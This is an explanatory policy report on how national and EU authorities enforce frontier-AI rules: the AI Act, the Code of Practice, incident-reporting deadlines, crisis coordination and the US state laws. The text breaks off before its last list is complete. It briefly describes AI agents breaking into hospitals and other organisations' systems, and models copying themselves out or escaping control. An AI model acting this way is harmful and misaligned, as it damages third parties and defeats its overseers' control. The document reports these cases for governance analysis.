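# Enforcing a shared frontier-AI standard through national authorities, with information sharing and crisis coordination

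## What it means to enforce a shared AI standard through national bodies

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Developers in the United States and China build most of them, and people in nearly every other country use them. The power to inspect a developer, fine it or order it to stop belongs mostly to national authorities, and that power is weaker outside their borders. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Each has to govern models made elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax".

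Under this arrangement, several states agree on a shared set of technical requirements, such as tests, safeguards, security and reporting, and each state's own authority applies them to developers. Enforcement stays at the national level, which makes this less ambitious than a world regulator, though governments could in principle create one.

A national body here means any public authority of one state that supervises, tests or sanctions developers. The European Commission's AI Office also counts, because it does this for the EU as a whole. What a national body can do depends heavily on where the developer is based. The home authority belongs to the state where the developer is based, and a host authority belongs to any other state where people use the model or where it does harm. In most countries, the national body is only ever a host authority.

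### Why one state's rules are not enough

International cooperation is slow and expensive, so states need a reason to pursue it. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis et al., 2024) gives four: harm that crosses borders, firms that move to states with laxer rules, uneven capacity among regulators, and the cost of incompatible rules.

The most obvious problem is cross-border harm. A model reaches its users over the internet, so an accident or misuse can do damage in a country that had no part in building it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) adds the problem of theft. A trained model is a set of files that a thief can copy exactly and run with far less computing power than it took to train. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) treats cross-border damage as inherent in the AI supply chain and describes the law on who should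 compensate victims as underdeveloped.

Economists and lawyers call the second reason regulatory arbitrage. The article *AI regulation* models it as a simple game. A government restricts conduct it thinks harms its citizens. Companies then either adapt their products or arrange their business so that the rule no longer applies to them. The government can tolerate some evasion or try to regulate across borders. The model is stylised and does not document actual firms moving. Trager and colleagues describe the same pressure from the other side, where states weaken their rules to give domestic firms an edge.

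Countries differ in their capacity to test frontier models because testing takes specialists, tools and money. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) rated the readiness of 24 countries from public documents. Fewer than 40% had relatively stable arrangements for safety audits and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and high-income countries did better overall. The ratings are qualitative judgements by a writing group drawn largely from Beijing institutions, so small differences between countries mean little, but the general picture is believable. A common standard would help. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that it spares each regulator from having to identify the necessary safety rules for itself.

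*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for technical protocols alongside laws, finds that national regimes share aims but lack a common technical language for describing AI risk. As a result, developers have to test and document the same model again for each market. If two regulators test a model using different tasks and risk categories, they may also reach different conclusions and have no way of telling why.

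A shared standard can be narrow and leave states free to disagree about many other AI rules, because the benefits of cooperation vary by policy area. Dennis and colleagues examined nine areas and found strong benefits in model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols, oversight of computing providers and content provenance. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation.

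### From agreement to sanction

Enforcing such a standard takes six steps:

1. States agree what the standard requires.
2. Each state writes it into national law.
3. National bodies inspect developers.
4. They sanction breaches.
5. Other states, or an international body, check that each state is really doing this.
6. States act against those that are not.

Enforcement in host states is already weak at the stage of national law. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Several have set up an AI institute, a government body that tests advanced models and develops test methods, but almost none of the evaluation bodies in the sample has the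 power to act on its findings.

How much access an inspector needs depends on the test. Some tests only require putting questions to the model and reading the answers. Others require access to the model's internals or its training environment, which a spy would also want. Partly for that reason, Trager and colleagues would leave inspection to domestic regulators. A state with leading developers is more likely to accept inspection by its own officials than by an international team that may include officials from rival states.

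Other states then have to decide whether to trust those officials. They could use mutual recognition, in which one state accepts another's certificate or inspection in place of its own. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes certification by accredited third parties as a way to give regulators with different laws that confidence. But one careless inspector could then let a model into every market at once. Peer review, in which other states or an international body assess how a state enforces the standard, is meant to guard against this. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body for electrical goods, combines mutual recognition with peer review. Its testing bodies review one another, and member jurisdictions may not repeat each other's tests.

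A reviewer can look at the law on the books or at what officials do with it. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, does both. For AI the check on practice looks like the more important one, given how many provisions exist on paper and how few bind anyone. The groundwork for either method is thin: the World Internet Conference found relatively stable arrangements for "mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution, and cross-border enforcement" in fewer than 30% of its 24 countries. (It scored all three together, so the figure can't tell us which is missing.)

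Trager and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for acting against a state that fails to enforce the standard. An international organisation would certify states, and national regulators would oversee firms. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell advanced chips to those states. If states had to write these bans into law to be certified, enforcement would be the default, and states would have to act together to avoid it.

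The mechanism is clever, but it depends on members being able to do without whatever they shut out. Losing access to large markets gives a small state a strong reason to comply, but a group of host states that shuts out the United States or China loses many of the best models. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose critique Schwab and colleagues set out to test, argues that international instruments cannot bind a US government that regards control over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative, and that states without frontier developers should concentrate on how people deploy the models. He seems right about the balance of power at this step, but the earlier steps could still be useful because a state can inspect and sanction within its own market whatever the others do.

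### One developer, three states

In a hypothetical case, a company called Kestrel trains a frontier model in state A and sells access to it over the internet in states B and C. State A has given its authority full powers over developers. State B has a law that applies to any developer selling there. State C regulates only the organisations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, which is the common pattern among the jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues mapped.

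| Authority | What it can see | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| A (home) | Kestrel's staff, training records, test results and internal logs | Changes to the model, or a shutdown for all customers; fines |
| B (host, with a law on developers) | Documents that Kestrel must file to sell in B; the model as customers see it; records of users in B | Fines; withdrawal of the model from B's market; orders to users in B |
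| C (host, with a law on users only) | The damage in C; records of users in C | Orders to users in C; nothing addressed to Kestrel |

Suppose a customer in B sets up an AI agent, a program that uses Kestrel's model to carry out tasks by itself, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers in C. C's authority has the least information and the fewest powers of the three, even though the victim is in C. It can examine the hospital's systems and tell other hospitals to disconnect theirs. It does not know whether the customer asked for the break-in or the agent did it unprompted, because the instructions are on the customer's machines in B. It also does not know whether Kestrel had seen such behaviour in testing, because those results are in A.

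B's authority can stop the customer and take the model off B's market. Only A's authority can make Kestrel change or withdraw the model everywhere, but nobody in A has been hurt, and A collects taxes from Kestrel. If Kestrel had published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, even A's authority could not withdraw it everywhere, because anyone with a copy could go on running it.

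B might protect C unintentionally. If B's law requires changes to the model itself, Kestrel may find it cheaper to sell the safer version everywhere. If documents are enough to satisfy the law, Kestrel can write extensive documentation for B and little for C about the same model. Schwab and colleagues report arguments for both outcomes under EU rules. One author they cite holds that companies can comply separately in each market because the expensive part, building the model, is already done. Another replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model, and that customising it for each market would cost too much. Which of them is right will vary by requirement, so a host authority that wants influence beyond its market should care a good deal about whether its rules require changes to the model or only documents.

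### Sharing, reporting and response

In the Kestrel case, each authority lacks something that another has. The remedy is at least three different things, though officials and companies tend to discuss it as one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates them. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

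Information sharing is the continuing exchange of findings on risks, tests and near misses, not tied to any one event. For example, Kestrel might discover a way past its safeguards and warn other developers, or A's AI institute, before anyone uses it. Information flows in several directions, and sharing it depends on trust. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority that a defined event has happened, usually within a deadline and usually because the law requires it. After the break-in, Kestrel files a report with A and perhaps with B. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it while the incident is still unfolding. The developer's technical, legal and security teams usually lead the response, and in serious cases government agencies join them.

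Confusing these does practical harm. If a remark in an information-sharing forum can trigger a duty to report, Kestrel's lawyers will tell its engineers to keep quiet. If a report must explain the cause within days, the authority will get a guess. Perhaps the Forum's most useful warning is that receiving reports does not by itself enable an authority to act on them.

The Forum prefers narrow definitions and longer deadlines, which suit its members, the companies that would have to file the reports. It would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, so authorities may never hear of them. According to a comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite, neither California's frontier AI law nor the EU's AI Act requires companies to report near misses or provides a way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. The Forum's own sharing agreement, signed in March 2025, began among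 its member companies, and in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share with governments.

States also need crisis coordination, which the Forum's developer-centred scheme mostly leaves out. This means that several authorities assess an incident together and act by agreement while it is under way. A, B and C, for example, would work out together what the agent did and who would order what. Such coordination depends on preparation. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a May 2026 post on designing escalation rules, concludes that even carefully designed rules fail if the definitions of incidents have gaps or the deciding body lacks the data it needs. Few countries have prepared. The World Internet Conference credits 14 of its 24 countries with relatively stable participation in international mechanisms and standards work, but only 7 with arrangements for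 cross-border notification and joint exercises, and 6 with arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### What the existing frameworks have in common

Countries could base a shared standard on existing texts. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, covers nine: six bills from US states, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the commitments that companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal by the developer Anthropic. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, which sets out the severe risks from their models and how they will manage them. Developers would also assess each model's risks, take measures to reduce them, and publish the framework, with redactions if necessary. Every text except Anthropic's adds security measures, such as protecting the model's weights from theft.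 Many of the nine also require incident reports.

CSIS attributes the similarity between US and European rules more to the people involved than to imitation of Brussels. The same companies, academics and campaigners took part in drafting on both sides of the Atlantic between 2023 and 2025. The agreement is therefore real, but the provisions that survived are roughly those the companies would accept. Later US bills omitted provisions for a full shutdown, and New York removed a duty not to release a model whose risks are too high. CSIS observes that when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in 2026, no authority could have compelled it to do so. Kestrel's home authority is better equipped than the real ones because it can switch off a model everywhere.

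The texts differ most on which models and which events they cover. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's strictest tier starts at 10²⁵ operations, and the AI Office can add smaller models. By the May 2026 estimates that CSIS used, the state thresholds cover three models and the EU's covers about eighteen. The current US bills define catastrophe by at least 50 or 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts serious cybersecurity breaches and violations of fundamental rights. If no patient died, Kestrel's break-in could be a serious incident under the EU's definition but fall far short of a catastrophe under the American ones. Reporting deadlines run from 24 hours to 15 days, depending on the law and the harm.

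Some of the overlap extends beyond Europe and America. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, finds the same worries about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control in Chinese, Korean and Emirati frameworks, and a threshold near 10²⁶ operations in both China and South Korea. The piece somewhat overstates how far governments have converged, because the Emirati framework it describes belongs to a company, G42, and one of the Chinese frameworks belongs to a research laboratory and its partner. It acknowledges that the legal instruments are often incompatible.

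The EU's member states share one rulebook, but neither comparison identifies a technical standard that several states outside the EU have agreed to enforce on frontier developers. Of the nine texts in the CSIS comparison, only the laws of California, New York and Illinois had passed as binding rules in their own right. The EU's code is voluntary, though the AI Act behind it is binding. The states that have rules broadly agree on what a responsible developer does, but they have not yet agreed on which developers must do it, which tests count as proof, or which events must be reported.

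## The European Union: a common rulebook with central and national enforcers

Through the AI Act, the member states of the European Union have agreed which developers a standard covers in their own market, what those developers must document and which events they must report. Other states have left these questions open. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states. Under Article 2, a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must comply wherever it is established (*EU AI Act*, 2024, archived by AGORA).

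National authorities enforce much of the Act, but the member states have given most of the power over frontier developers to the Commission's AI Office. Their own authorities still provide complaints and information and help with inspections. The EU is therefore a partial example of enforcement through national bodies. It had a central enforcer available, and a group of states without one would need a substitute.

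### Who enforces what

The Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built on one, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. The company that puts either on the market is its provider. An organisation that uses a system in its work is a deployer.

The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers, which it exercises through the AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that also checks whether toys and machinery are safe, supervise most systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this division by giving the AI Office sole responsibility for systems made by the same corporate group as their underlying model, and for any system inside a very large online platform or search engine.

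| What is on the market | Who enforces the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A system from the same corporate group as the model it runs on | AI Office, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure, regulated products, policing and courts |
| A system inside a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| Most other systems, and most organisations that use AI | National authorities |
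| A system that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

A chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model therefore falls to the AI Office, while a recruitment tool that a Spanish company builds on the same model falls to Spain. The preamble to the Omnibus justifies this division by citing the need for coherence and the reach of the systems involved. A central office also spares the other states from depending on one national regulator's budget and priorities. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the authority of the country where a company has its main European base leads the case, so Ireland's regulator leads for most of the large American platforms. Central enforcement still depends on the AI Office's budget, and the Omnibus provides for "adequate resources" only subject to the normal budget procedure.

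Two bodies advise the Commission and the member states but cannot give orders to developers. The AI Board has one representative from each member state and helps national authorities coordinate. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, and the Commission informs the Board before acting on an alert. National authorities can also consult the panel's experts for a fee, which should help small states that cannot employ their own specialists.

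The Omnibus gives delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. These rules were due to apply in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until then, national authorities mostly have the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules to enforce.

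### One request to the AI Office and back

Suppose that Kestrel, the developer from the earlier example, is based outside the EU, and that states B and C are members. Kestrel sells a chatbot built on its own model, and its legal representative is in B. C's authority finds that the chatbot does not tell people they are talking to a machine, which the Act has required since 2 August 2026.

C's authority cannot order Kestrel to fix this, because the chatbot is the AI Office's responsibility. Under Article 75(2a), which the Omnibus added, C's authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request through C's single point of contact, the authority that each member state designates for this. The request must name Kestrel, describe the facts, and explain which provisions the authority thinks Kestrel has infringed and why. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and, within four months,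 either reply that it intends to act or explain why it will not.

The AI Office can ask Kestrel for information, and it sends a copy of the request to the authority in B, where Kestrel's legal representative is. It can ask B's authority to inspect on its behalf, or send its own officials into Kestrel's premises in the EU after informing B. If Kestrel obstructs them, B must help, with the police if necessary. If B's law requires a judge to authorise the search, the judge can check that it is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot review whether it is necessary or demand information from the AI Office's file. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on whether the AI Office's decision was legal. States outside the EU share no such court, and few of them seem likely to admit foreign inspectors on these terms.

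The AI Office then sends Kestrel its preliminary findings. Kestrel may offer commitments, and the AI Office can close the case by making them binding. Otherwise, the AI Office can order changes and impose a fine, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover if Kestrel still does not comply. The AI Office must notify C's authority before restricting or recalling the chatbot in C. It also reports major developments and the outcome to C's single point of contact, leaving out anything confidential. C's authority may therefore learn that Kestrel has changed its product but not see the evidence.

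Confidentiality rules apply to the whole exchange. Article 78 of the Act obliges the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, and to request only the data they strictly need. The Omnibus adds that information from the AI Office's investigations of systems may be used only for the purposes of the Act. Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if those regulators have signed an arrangement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. These arrangements have to be negotiated before an incident, because there will not be time during one.

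C's authority has less to rely on if it suspects the model rather than the chatbot. Article 88, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, lets the authority ask the Commission to use its powers where this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work, but sets no deadline for a reply. Article 75(3) gives the AI Office 30 days to hand over what it considers relevant when a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model. But the high-risk rules have been postponed, so this route will have little use before December 2027. For now, national authorities are guaranteed a reply about chatbots but not about frontier models, which seems the wrong way round because frontier models pose the most severe risks.

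### How the Code of Practice becomes a technical standard

Article 55 of the Act sets out the duties for frontier models in less than a page. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. These duties are too general for an engineer to work from, and two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a company had complied.

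The Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) breaks these duties down into ten commitments. The Act requires providers to assess systemic risks, and the Code lists four that they must always examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. A provider must define in advance how much of each risk it would accept, test the model against those limits, and go ahead only if the results fall within them. The Code also spells out "adequate" cybersecurity as a list of measures to prevent insiders and outsiders from stealing the model's weights. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too, with some exceptions, such as when a provider cannot find qualified ones.

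Before release, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report. The report covers the model's characteristics and how the company assessed and reduced its risks, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

The Code has a large gap as a shared standard, though, because it fixes the procedure but leaves each developer to decide, and justify, what level of risk is acceptable. The AI Office can compare two Model Reports step by step and still find that one company would release a model that the other would hold back. The drafters may have had little choice, since there is no agreed way to measure these risks. But a foreign authority that accepted a Model Report in place of its own review would also be accepting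 the company's risk tolerance.

Signing the Code changes less in law than companies sometimes suggest. The preamble to the Omnibus states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not create a "presumption of conformity". Official European standards do create one, so a product that meets such a standard counts as lawful unless an authority shows otherwise. Signatories and non-signatories have the same duties, but signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to demonstrate it some other way.

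In practice the difference is larger. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and that other providers could expect more requests for information and access. It can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed.

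### What counts as a serious incident, and who hears of it

The Act's definition of a serious incident appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the whole law, and the Omnibus left it unchanged. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
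- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Near misses fall outside it because the harm must have happened, and a break-in that the victim stops in time may fall outside it too. The Code goes further by setting a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which include the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out.

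The Code sets deadlines for frontier models, and Article 73 of the Act sets deadlines for high-risk systems. The European Commission (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 distinguishes the two and does not cover the duty on models.

| What happened | Frontier model, under the Code | High-risk system, under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
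| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate category |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

These are outer limits for a first report. The Code then requires an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. All these deadlines come from the Code, although BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributes them to the AI Act. For models, the Act requires only a report "without undue delay". Meta has not signed any part of the Code, so it has no fixed deadline.

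The deadline runs from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. This is a sensible rule for the company, but it can make the real delay much longer. In the Kestrel example, the hospital would know within hours that someone had broken into its computers, but tracing the intrusion to a Kestrel model might take weeks, and Kestrel's five days would start only then.

Reports about frontier models go to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. For high-risk systems, the provider reports to the authority of the state where the incident occurred (Springlex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, 2024). Under a later paragraph, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission (reproduced by DATUREX, 2024).

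The Omnibus reverses this for high-risk systems under the AI Office's control. Their providers report to the AI Office, which promptly passes the information to the state where the provider or its legal representative is located. If such a system from Kestrel injured someone in C, the authority in B would be entitled to the report, but the new paragraph does not mention the state where the injury happened. The AI Office could still tell C, and probably would, but the rule puts the provider's location ahead of the victim's. This should be corrected before the high-risk rules apply.

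Companies may hesitate to report if they expect a report to count against them. The Commission has stated that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* expresses doubt that this will hold in practice. The first few cases will probably settle the question. If the AI Office opens a penalty case based on a prompt and candid report, other companies may become more reluctant to report.

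The European Commission also wants its incident monitoring to match the common reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, wherever possible. That would let authorities in countries such as Japan or Canada read a European report without converting its categories to their own.

### Cyberattacks have a crisis procedure and AI models do not

The EU has a faster and more complete arrangement for cyberattacks. Its NIS2 Directive covers important organisations such as hospitals, energy suppliers and cloud providers. When one of them suffers a significant incident, it must send an early warning to its national response team or authority within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The warning covers little more than whether the cause may be malicious and whether other countries could be affected. An initial assessment follows within 72 hours, and a final report within a month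 of that assessment. These stages let organisations report quickly without sacrificing accuracy, because nobody expects an explanation on the first day.

Under the directive, if an incident affects other member states, the national authority informs them and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The national response teams belong to a standing network in which they exchange technical details and help each other. EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network, sits above it and is made up of the officials who manage cyber crises in each state. It handles large-scale incidents, which are those that overwhelm one state's capacity to respond or have a significant impact on at least two states. Its members build a common picture of the situation, assess the consequences, propose countermeasures and brief political leaders. They also hold exercises so that they know each other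 before an incident occurs.

NIS2 is a directive, so each state has to write it into national law. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline, the Commission formally warned 19 states that they had not fully done so. Still, NIS2 specifies what matters in a crisis: who contacts whom, at what threshold, and who joins the meeting.

Nothing equivalent exists for AI models. The AI Act provides for incident reports, alerts from the scientific panel and a power to withdraw a model, but it has no threshold at which authorities must convene and no network of officials on call. Its only fixed deadline for answering a national authority's request for action is four months, and that applies to AI systems. The AI Board, through which member states coordinate and advise, has no procedure for managing an emergency. The nearest substitute is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which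 lets the Commission require very large platforms to take measures during a serious threat to public security or health. This power could cover a chatbot inside a social network, but not a model that developers reach through a programming interface.

The cyber arrangements would cover some AI incidents. If Kestrel's agent had shut down hospitals in B and C, the hospitals would have reported within a day and EU-CyCLONe could have met. It would have known a lot about the damage but very little about the agent. Kestrel's report would have gone to the AI Office, up to four days after the hospitals' first warnings, even if Kestrel had learned of the attack when they did. The Act sets no deadline for the AI Office to exchange information with the cyber authorities. Its rule that information from investigations of systems may be used only for the purposes of the Act might even hinder that exchange.

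Part of this gap looks easy to close. The Commission already joins EU-CyCLONe when a large-scale incident is likely to have a significant impact on services that NIS2 covers. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, the Commission could probably send someone from that office without any new law. But that would help only with cyberattacks. There would still be no forum for dealing with a model that gave usable help with a biological weapon, or one that escaped its developer's control but had not yet disrupted anything.

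### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a provider to fix problems or reduce risks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

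These powers are formally strong, but they have limits that matter for frontier models. The Omnibus introduced searches of premises only for AI systems and only inside the EU. Most frontier developers train their models elsewhere, so to examine the models themselves, the AI Office depends on documents and on technical access that the provider grants.

It is also unclear whether the Commission can evaluate a model before release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that it can. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and a developer resisting an early evaluation would surely cite that exclusion. Signatories of the Code have at least promised a Model Report before release.

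Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes other channels the AI Office has opened to outsiders. Employees and contractors can report a provider anonymously. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain that the model's provider has broken its duties. Ordinary citizens can complain about AI systems under the AI Office's authority, and the office may forward these complaints to a national authority. Their complaints cannot concern the duties of model providers, so someone harmed by a frontier model's missing safeguards would have to complain about the product instead.

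The Commission took its first formal step within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. One set asked about safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Judging by the numbers known so far, the AI Office gave copyright and transparency at least as much attention as catastrophic risk.

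Accounts of these requests differ on the date and leave some doubt about whether companies had to answer. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". The earlier date looks more likely, because his firm represents providers in their dealings with the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday. Companies need not answer a "simple" request about an AI system. But requests about models fall under Article 91, which has no separate category of simple requests. A provider that ignores a request under that article risks a fine, so these requests do seem to have been binding.

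The Commission took a harder line in September, after a series of incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. The Commission also declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU. The omission matters because the Act largely exempts research and testing on models that have not yet reached the market.

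Whether the Commission uses its strongest powers will depend partly on politics. Soares reports that when it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Researchers and campaigners had urged the Commission to act early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind that appeal, argued that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, as happened under the GDPR and NIS2. He is probably right, but this need not be a sign of weakness, because an order to stop selling a product until it complies would hurt a company that earns tens of billions a year more than most fines would.

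### The Grok images: many regulators, one chatbot

At the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok produced such images on a large scale, and some appeared to show children. The AI Office could not yet take enforcement action against model providers, and the AI Act did not yet ban such systems, so regulators used other laws available to them.

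Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within a day of each other in January. The British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, and California's attorney general opened one under state law. Later that month, the Commission began formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security. In February, Ireland's data protection authority started an inquiry under the GDPR. All of these authorities were examining the same chatbot and much the same conduct, under at least five different laws, and no body was responsible for coordinating them.

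In mid-January, X announced that the Grok account on X would no longer let any user edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block the generation of such images of real people in places where they were illegal. The second measure is a clear case of country-by-country compliance, because the same request to the same chatbot would succeed or fail depending on where the user was. Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks within weeks, after assurances from the company.

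The episode bears on the dispute over whether strict rules in one market make a model safer everywhere. If a company can satisfy a country's law with a filter at the border, it has little reason to change the model for everyone else. But simultaneous pressure from many sources did produce one worldwide restriction in about two weeks. Uncoordinated regulators can evidently get a company to act quickly when the harm is visible and the fix is easy. They would have much less basis for acting on a dangerous capability that only specialists can detect.

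EU lawmakers responded by using the Omnibus to add a prohibition that applies from 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also bans systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Fines for a breach can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The preamble lists qualifying safeguards, from training the model to refuse to filtering its output. A company could therefore comply with the ban by using a filter that works only in Europe.

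A repeat of the affair inside the EU would go to the AI Office, because Grok is part of a very large platform. That should be simpler than leaving it to 27 national authorities, but the Commission would still be working under two laws, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. According to the preamble, it may use information obtained under one to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Ireland would keep its data protection case, and Ofcom and the authorities in Jakarta and Kuala Lumpur would remain outside the arrangement.

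## The United States: state laws, federal powers and effects abroad

Most of the developers that European regulators are trying to supervise are American, so the home authority for much of the world is in the United States, where several bodies share the role. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. Congress does not appear to have passed one by early October 2026, so the federal government relies on voluntary agreements and older powers written for other purposes. In June 2026 it used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic, and two of the company's models went offline worldwide.

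### Three state laws with a common core

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first and has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought RAISE into line with California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

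The three laws share most of their definitions almost word for word. Frontier developers are those whose models pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and large ones are those that also pass the $500 million revenue threshold. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. Large ones must also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments at each release.

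Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risk they have found in their internal use of their models. Because the EU largely exempts unreleased models, California officials may learn of some dangers before the AI Office does.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened |
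| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

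All three laws count the same four events as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
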